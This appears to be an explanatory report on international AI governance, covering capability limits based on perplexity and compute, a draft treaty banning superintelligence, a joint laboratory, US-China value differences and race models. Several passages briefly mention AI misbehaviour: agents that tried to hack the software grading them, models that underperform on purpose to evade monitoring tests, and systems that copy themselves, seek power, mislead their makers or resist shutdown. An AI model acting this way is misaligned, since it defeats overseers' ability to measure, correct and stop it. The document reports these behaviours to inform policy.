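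The number would come mainly from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability it gave to the token that did come next at position i. Over a text of N tokens, the model's loss is

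L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. A common limit would therefore be a floor, and laboratories would promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

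Perplexity has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and laboratories can measure it without writing new test questions. But their figures would be comparable only if they used the same test text and kept it out of their training data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for doing them well.

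Figures from Kaplan's reply show that models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index of general capability that Anthropic uses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes a larger gap between GPT-4o and o3, which scored 149 at roughly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

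Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A company could easily alter its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Or it could comply honestly and put its effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

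He would keep loss as one measure and add three more: the general capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to put into a treaty. Someone has to choose the tests, and a model that was good at evading monitoring might also do badly on purpose when tested for it. A company also has to train the model before it can learn the results. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) notes that Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November, that it has not released, so a limit that applied only at release would not have covered them.

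Compute is easier to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. In 2023, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would have seemed high enough to cover only the most powerful future systems, but in 2026 it would have missed many of them.

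### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Other proposals would ban superintelligence. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The statement is a single sentence and leaves open how a prohibition would work. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted another call for a ban in 2026.

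*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a complete draft agreement with fifteen articles, many of which borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published it in November 2025, and a conference version appeared in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in July 2026. MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

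Article I obliges each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the same article, anyone who trains a model beyond the agreed limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. In practice, the treaty would depend on these limits, which Articles II and IV express as the number of computing operations used in training.

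| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No report or permission | Up to a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Report, permission and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

The upper limit is low enough that 300 H100s could reach it in about 40 days at the table's pace, which assumes fast, low-precision arithmetic. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another like them or greatly improve an existing one. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be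 able to do before training it. They chose a low figure because they don't know how much training computation would make a model dangerous, and they want to leave a margin for better training methods.

Article III gives decision-making power to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council employs the specialists, coordinates the monitoring and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. Article XIV lets the Council amend any part of the treaty by consensus, while other parties may only make recommendations. Countries such as Japan or India would therefore have to make a large concession to join, because they would be agreeing in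 advance to amendments they had no vote on.

MIRI's staff have also considered a more equal arrangement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets nearly the same limits but gives power to a conference of all parties and a council of fifteen. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the council's seats, and elected states hold the other ten. The council decides most matters by majority. Other countries would find this fairer, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept that a majority could overrule them on a matter both consider vital to their security.

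Scher and colleagues argue that the two governments could bring in nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI hardware, and sanctioning reluctant ones. They estimate that if only those two kept the agreement, the next most advanced country would catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could take part as it does in nuclear controls. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States.

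Articles V to VII deal with chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, is a covered cluster. Within 120 days each party must find all such clusters on its territory, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but a university with 100 chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. The Technical Body must approve every transfer in advance. It also tracks new chips from the factory to their final location, and the Council may cap how many the world makes each year. Inspectors and instruments check what the chips are doing.

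Limits on chips alone would soon be insufficient if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues also use. After four years, a training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would match one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and sixteen chips could complete it in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

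Article VIII therefore restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, improved AI chips, and better ways to make them. The Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning researchers could do it under supervision, or prohibited. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Article IX requires each country to set up an agency to enforce these rules, and allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers.

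Scientists would probably resist this part of the draft most. Its closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but nuclear weapons research never had the millions of amateurs and open literature that AI research has. The restriction on chipmaking may trouble China more than the limits on training. Chinese chip factories are behind, and the draft would slow their efforts to catch up and let Washington veto sales of chipmaking machines to them. But China could buy chips from other parties to the agreement with a presumption of approval, and the United States would lose its lead in AI models.

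Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and Article XI covers disputes. Article XII lets parties use sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a project to build superintelligence. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits to detect whether smaller training runs are becoming dangerous. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date, and a country that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

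### One training run under the draft

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a general-purpose office assistant with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would take 500 H100s about 12 days at the same pace. The company owns the chips, but by now they are in a declared facility. Before training can start, Canada has to send the Technical Body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision and agree with the company on a few small changes that its engineers may make during training.

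An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the facility, and both must approve the run in writing. They check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. If the company's engineers have devised a more efficient training method, the inspectors must reject it, and the engineers may also have broken the research rules by inventing it. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not limit their reasons for refusing. Canada could complain about an unreasonable refusal, but only to the Executive Council, which consists of the two governments that sent the inspectors. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is more lenient, since a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days or ask for more time.

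Once training begins, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. After training, it can test the finished model, and if the model is unexpectedly capable, the director-general may lower the limits for everyone.

A year later the company wants to improve its assistant. It may apply for a further run of up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Article IV limits the size of each run but does not make clear whether five runs of just under 10<sup>23</sup> would count as one large run. Inspectors could refuse the fifth, but a real treaty would need to settle this in its text. If the company had wanted 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations from the start, it would have been refused unless the Technical Body had granted an exception, as it can for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

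The company could instead try to cheat with a hidden cluster of 16 chips, just below the size that must be registered. At the pace in the table, the original run would take a year, and any employee could report it during that time. That risk would be a strong deterrent for a company, but a government that controlled its own police and could threaten the employees would be much harder to stop.

### What the ban would cost, and how long it would last

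Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their plan does not exist, that their numbers are guesses, and that the agreement might eventually fail. Besides the sacrifices that supporters of a strict treaty commonly admit, they expect losses for industry and financial markets, and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the draft in one step. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path. The United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and begin to track chips within their own borders. Next they set up secure lines between senior officials and announce large training runs in advance. Only then do they negotiate limits. The early steps resemble the modest proposals for warnings and shared information, so governments could take them without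 deciding whether they wanted a ban. But Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more widely chips will spread and the harder each later step will be to check.

Delay has already weakened one assumption behind the draft agreement. The draft was expected to be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, partly because the models of that August did not seem capable enough to do much towards building superintelligence themselves. The draft therefore controls training but places fairly loose limits on how people use existing models. It says that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement must also control its use, by more invasive means. Dario Amodei's account of AI systems helping to build their successors suggests that this point is near or already past. If so, a government that signed the 2025 text today would stop the large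 training runs but leave thousands of AI systems capable of research running in its data centres. The restrictions on research would formally apply to these systems, but interviews with human scientists would not reveal what the systems were doing.

The most obvious objection to a ban is that the world would lose the benefits of better AI. Narrow systems for medicine and science could continue, and people would keep the general models they already have, which are far better than those of 2025. But the next general model might have led to treatments that no narrow system would find, and people would die without them, though nobody can count those deaths in advance. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is far beyond what regulators tolerate in other fields. This answer is convincing to someone who accepts that figure, but for someone who puts the chance at one in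 ten thousand, decades without better AI would be much too great a loss. Most of this disagreement is therefore about the size of the risk rather than the treaty.

Even people who agreed on the risk would dispute how long the halt should last. The draft anticipates that it could last for decades. It concedes that five years might reduce the danger substantially, but favors an agreement that can last longer in case the problem is hard. Restrictions might end after safety researchers had spent several years building a record of solving such problems, and after governments had dealt with misuse and the concentration of power. Since the Council acts by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could keep the ban in place after the other thought it had served its purpose. The other could then leave only by giving up its large chip clusters.

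Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to rely on. AI has since become much better at research, so weakness is less of a concern, but trust remains a problem because OpenAI's agents tried in July to hack the software that graded their work. The draft does not rule out a middle course, in which governments agree on a pause of a few years that continues only if both renew it. This would be easier to sign, but a government that expected the pause to end on schedule might spend it preparing to race.

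### A joint laboratory

The most demanding proposal is for states to develop advanced AI together and forbid its development anywhere else. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that member states do this through one secure, safety-focused institution, funding it jointly and sharing its benefits. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but the name also covers much milder plans, in which governments fund a shared research centre while companies carry on as before. Such a centre might produce useful safety research, but it would not slow AI development.

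A laboratory with a monopoly would need nearly everything in the draft by Scher and colleagues, since members would still have to find chips and stop secret projects. It would end the race without giving up the benefits of more capable AI, and it could take more time over each model because no rival would be about to overtake it. Scher and colleagues don't think this is enough, because they argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and an international body wouldn't either. They do list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, so such a laboratory could follow the ban.

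The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same difficulty, because American companies would have to hand over their best models and methods before anyone knew whether the institution would work. Before releasing its first model, its members would also have to agree on who could use its systems and for what, and on what the systems should refuse to do. Governments with very different values can put off those questions if they agree only to a ban.

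## What it means for governments' values to differ

Even if the United States and China agreed only to ban superintelligence, they would have to settle what the ban should prevent and what words such as "safety" and "control" mean in its text. People who doubt they can do this often say that the two governments have different values. That can mean at least five things, and the right response depends on which one is causing the problem.

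### Five kinds of difference

Some disputes are about interests. If TSMC can make only so many advanced chips this year, every chip that goes to a Chinese data centre is one an American company can't have. Washington and Beijing would compete for those chips even if they had the same constitution and moral philosophy. Governments with opposed interests need a bargain, in which each side gives up something for something it wants more.

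Differences of principle are harder to settle by bargaining. An American company may lawfully offer the public a chatbot that argues for an end to one-party rule in China, but a Chinese company that did so would almost certainly break Chinese law. American law protects such speech from the government, while the Chinese government holds that public order justifies suppressing it. No payment is likely to change either position. Governments usually deal with such differences by applying their own principles at home and leaving them out of the agreement, and the people who live under the harsher rule suffer for it.

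Governments that share the same principles can still disagree about how much to give up for a treaty, because one thinks the disaster they both fear is far more likely than the other does. People can disagree about a ban on superintelligence for the same reason. Evidence can help, for example if experts from both countries test the same model together and see the same result.

Sometimes the parties use one word for different things. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's social effects, gives "privacy" as an example. Americans tend to grow up thinking of privacy as an individual's natural right, while people raised in China are more likely to associate it with the family. Europeans discuss "data protection" where Americans would say "privacy". Delegations could sign a clause on privacy with different ideas of what they were promising. They would need to define the term or, better, describe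 what a company must do.

Differences in the form of government can cause trouble even between states that agree on everything else. If an American company broke an AI agreement, an employee might tell a newspaper, and a court might hear the case. Both would be much less likely in China, so American negotiators would probably want more inspections. Chinese negotiators worry that a new American president can abandon what the last one promised, as Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal. An agreement can reduce both problems by relying as little as possible on either country's domestic institutions.

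Most real disputes combine several of these differences. In a speech before the November 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent touched on nearly all of them. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and their approaches would not always converge, but that he hoped a new dialogue on superintelligence would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Theorists of AI races often reduce these differences to a single number, enmity, which measures how much worse a party rates its rival's safe success than its own. This is useful for studying races, but a negotiator who relied on it might offer the wrong remedy, such as money in a dispute over principle or agreed definitions in a dispute over chips.

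### Values in Chinese, American and European official texts

China's broadest official statement on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee, TC260, released in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It covers nearly thirty risks, from job losses to the criminal use of open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that a new appendix lists loss of control first among its principles and calls for humans to "retain the final decision-making authority". The drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also want regulators to grade risks by how AI is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the scale has five levels, the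 highest of which is "extremely serious".

The concern is older than this version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 edition as covering the extreme scenario of a self-aware AI beyond human control. But neither edition is binding. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers rather than foreign audiences, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic speech.

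China's binding rules have a different emphasis. The Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony but also freedom and democracy. Zou and Zhang, who study law and the media, say the rules focus particularly on "information content safety and security".

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists for companies 31 "safety risks" in training data and model output. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, but also the promotion of terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, most of the rest concern commercial violations and harm to other people's rights, such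 as privacy, and none is loss of control.

The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each of the eight risks to socialist values. At least 90% of the answers testers sample must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some about China's political system and history, so it can't pass by making the model refuse anything political. The regulators evidently want models that discuss politics in an approved way.

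On paper, Chinese officials worry about many of the same catastrophes as Western researchers, but so far they have mostly required companies to control content. Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the priority. They also think China is likely to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, so the gap between China's guidance and its binding rules could shrink.

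American policy documents put winning first. A January 2025 executive order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan that followed in July, *Winning the Race*, treats regulation largely as an obstacle. In Shenzhen, Trump said that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports. His administration also has views about what models should say. A July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but companies remain free to offer the public other models.

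The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. It bans some uses, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. But the act doesn't apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so its protections don't cover some of the uses that would matter most in a treaty between rival states.

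Governments seem to start from different questions about AI. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which compares principles drawn up by Chinese and EU expert groups, argues that ethical pluralism is more about people asking different questions than about their giving different answers to the same one. Chinese regulators ask what a model's output might do to social order, American officials ask whether a rule would make them lose their lead, and European legislators ask whose rights a system might violate. Any of the three could support a rule against loss of control, but none has made preventing it the main purpose of its AI policy.

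### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese standard has two English titles. Its authors translated *anquan* as "security". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety", because they thought the standard dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Both translations are correct, because *anquan* covers both ideas. German and Spanish also use one word for the two, so this is hardly peculiar to Chinese culture.

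The word *anquan* does have a broader meaning in Chinese politics. Xi Jinping's doctrine of national security, announced in 2014, treats political security as fundamental, including the security of the Communist Party's rule. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may therefore mean a model that escapes its developers, a hacker who steals it, or a chatbot that undermines the party. English usage has moved in a similar direction. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name when it became CAISI.

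Suppose that a treaty required each party to report "serious AI safety incidents", and the Chinese text used *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Beijing might expect the United States to report the theft of a model's weights, which American officials would regard as a security matter outside the treaty. Beijing might also report that a chatbot had insulted a national hero, which Washington would not consider an incident. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, terms are presumed to have the same meaning in each authentic text. If the texts diverge, the parties should adopt the meaning that best reconciles them, given the treaty's purpose. Lawyers could base arguments on this rule, but the two governments would still have to settle the dispute themselves. They could avoid most of the dispute by listing the events to report, such as an AI system entering a computer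 that its developer had no permission to use.

### How much of the difference is misunderstanding

Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* describes a 2020 argument by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu that the cultural obstacles to cooperation on AI can be overcome. They think mistrust between East Asia and the West comes more from misunderstandings, and less from fundamental disagreements, than most people suppose.

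The Chinese text of China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal for the country to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions mistranslated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate AI industries by 2030. Western accounts of China's social credit system have often been wrong too. The system at the time consisted of separate schemes, many of which dealt with fraud or unpaid debts, though many people believe that it gives every citizen a single score.

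A president's words can change when they are reported. IANS quotes Trump as telling the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "robust regulation" of superintelligence. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Someone who opposes globalist rules might still accept strict American ones, or a treaty Washington helped write, but someone who opposes robust rules would probably reject all of these. A Chinese diplomat who read only one of the reports could misjudge what the United States might accept.

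But some of the differences are real and deep. Better translation would not persuade the Communist Party to allow organised opposition, or the US Supreme Court to let the government ban criticism of itself. A careful reading of the Chinese standard confirms much of what Western critics suspect, so understanding it better may not bring agreement. Better understanding can do little about a conflict over who should rule. It should help most with mistaken beliefs about the other side's intentions, like Schmidt's, which are common and can contribute to a race.

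ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain, including over how the individual, society and the state should relate to each other. But they argue that governments don't need to agree about everything, and can sometimes agree on a practice without agreeing on the ethics behind it. That seems right for the rules that matter most to safety, although it's unclear how long such an agreement would last.

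### What scientists and the public agree on

Scientists from China and the West have agreed in detail on some of the dangers of AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, greatly help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. Later statements, from Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, called for emergency preparations between states and for verifiable red lines.

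These statements are good evidence that nothing in Chinese or Western culture prevents experts from agreeing on precise rules, but much weaker evidence about governments. The participants already cared enough about the problem to attend, and they could not make concessions on behalf of their countries. A Chinese scientist as prominent as Yao probably could not keep signing such statements if officials strongly objected, but officials may tolerate the statements without supporting them. Framework 2.0 later included some of the same concerns. Scientists may have influenced its drafters, or the drafters may have reached these views by watching the technology.

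The meetings may matter more as a channel of communication than as evidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed out to Noema that American and Soviet scientists kept talking at the Pugwash conferences throughout the Cold War, even when cooperation between their governments seemed very distant.

Surveys cover far more people, but their questions tend to be less relevant. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos questioned about 23,000 adults online in 32 countries. Of the Chinese respondents, 83% agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of the Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes, so the real gap could be smaller. In any case, a person can like AI products and still want a ban on superintelligence.

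The Moral Machine, an online game whose results appeared in 2018, came closer to testing values. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Players around the world tended to save more lives rather than fewer, and people rather than animals. But the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The players were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so they don't represent their countries well. Still, the pattern is roughly what a treaty negotiator would hope for, with broad agreement that mass death is bad and more disagreement over finer priorities.

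Another survey, in 2016, suggests that beliefs can differ more than values do. Among 352 machine learning researchers, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74 years. The 74-year figure now looks far too long, so experience should have narrowed the gap.

None of these surveys shows what a government would do. Public opinion constrains American presidents to some extent and Chinese leaders less directly, and neither public has had to decide whether an actual treaty is worth the sacrifices it would require.

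### Three ways to agree without sharing values

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls contrasted two ways people with different values can live under common rules, a modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus. A modus vivendi is peace or cooperation that depends on the current balance of power and interests. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty as long as it would gain nothing by breaking it, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

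In an overlapping consensus, the parties accept the same principles, each for its own moral reasons. Rawls uses religious toleration to show how this differs from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so toleration was only a truce that either side would have ended once it was strong enough. Where believers later found grounds for toleration within their own faith, it could survive a change in their relative numbers. Rawls had the citizens of a democracy in mind and treated relations with unjust governments separately, but the distinction also applies to states.

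The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges might hold opposite theories of punishment and still both think that ten years in prison is too much for stealing a bicycle. When such people disagree about an abstraction, Sunstein says, they "move to a level of greater particularity". Diplomats often try the reverse, starting with grand principles and hoping the details will follow.

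Rawls's two terms describe why an agreement lasts, and Sunstein's describes how much the parties have agreed on, so one AI rule can fall under more than one of them. A cap on the compute used for training would be a modus vivendi. The United States would give up its lead only because China had stopped as well. Either government would lose its reason to keep the cap if it found a way to train large models in secret, so such a rule needs constant checking.

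A ban on using AI to create a plague could rest on an overlapping consensus. An American liberal might support it because everyone has a right to life, a Chinese official because the state has a duty to protect the people, and a religious believer because life is sacred. All three would presumably still support it if their own country became dominant. But a shared principle doesn't guarantee that governments will follow it. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then ran an enormous secret weapons programme that violated it.

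A duty to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release is a good candidate for an incompletely theorised agreement. The United States might want the tests in order to stop terrorists, China to preserve social stability, and the European Union to protect fundamental rights. They would have to agree on the tests and on what counts as failing, but they could disagree about why failure matters. Framework 2.0 already suggests keeping sensitive data about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of training, and a Western developer could do the same for different reasons.

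An agreement that leaves out the parties' reasons is quick to reach, but this omission is also its main weakness. Suppose the parties have agreed to test chatbots, and AI agents then begin to run laboratory equipment. A government that wanted to stop terrorists would extend the tests to these agents, while one mainly worried about public panic might see no need. The parties would discover only then that they had never agreed on the tests' purpose. Some philosophers also object that rules without shared reasons cannot command loyalty. That objection is less worrying for a test with a clear pass mark than for a broad promise to develop AI responsibly, which every government can sign without changing what it does.

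*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes agreements in which people accept an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but would apply it differently. Such agreements help countries adopt constitutions, and courts can later work out what the formula requires. An AI treaty would probably have no court with that authority, so if the two governments interpreted a formula differently, it might stay ambiguous until a crisis.

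### Whether censorship counts as safety

Chinese regulators list incitement against the socialist system as a safety risk, alongside terrorism and invasions of privacy. They could point out that every government and AI company restricts some output. American officials also treat political content as a security matter. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

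A useful test is whether the other government would consider the same event harmful if it happened in its own country. Instructions for making a virus pass this test, since an epidemic would be a disaster in either country. A chatbot that criticises the ruling party fails it, because Americans see criticism of their government as a normal part of politics. By this standard, political censorship doesn't count as safety for the purposes of an international agreement, even if a national regulator calls it that. Some cases are mixed. A fabricated video of a massacre could start a deadly riot anywhere, but a government can also call a true report of a massacre a fabrication.

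An agreement should name the dangers it covers, so that countries cannot meet its requirements with content rules and it does not endorse those rules. If the agreement behind Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries required only that each country test its models for safety, China could submit its existing content tests. A model could pass them without anyone checking whether it would resist being shut down or help with a cyberattack. Those tests' 90% pass mark also makes little sense for the gravest dangers, where a single failure might be disastrous.

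### Whose control "human control" means

Both governments say they want people to stay in charge of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nine days earlier, Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". So far this is closer to Sunstein's abstract formula than to an overlapping consensus, because neither man said which humans he meant.

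Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Chinese leadership's fears as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A party that claims to represent the whole people may see the two as the same. In the United States, the people who control the strongest models are mostly unelected company executives or, in a war, military commanders who answer to the president. European law comes closer to using human control to protect the individual. For some uses of remote facial recognition, the AI Act requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for the police.

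A treaty to prevent a loss of control needs only the narrowest of these meanings. It could require that a named operator be able to stop any large AI system within a fixed time, and that developers show in tests that the system doesn't interfere with being stopped. American and Chinese engineers could agree on how to run such tests without discussing democracy. But an AI system that reliably obeyed a dictator would pass these tests. It might also make the dictator more secure, since rulers have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and such a system could replace many of them.

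## Why rivals race even when both fear the result

Two governments could agree that losing control of AI would be a disaster, agree on a text to prevent it, and still both rush to build superintelligence, without either being foolish. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two simple situations in which this can happen. Much of the argument about an AI treaty is over which of these situations the United States and China are in.

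### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get five years, although both would have preferred the one year they would get by keeping silent. A promise to keep silent would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

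The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter will stay if they expect the other to stay, but will go after a hare if they expect the other to leave.

Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both prisoners confess. The stag hunt has two, one in which both hunters stay and one in which both leave. If rival states are in a stag hunt, a treaty mainly has to reassure each state that the other will comply. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, it must also remove the advantage of cheating.

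People who say that nobody can risk stopping work on AI usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes this view, describes them as wanting to stop but believing that someone else, especially China, would then build the technology, with worse results.

### A model of teams that cut corners

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

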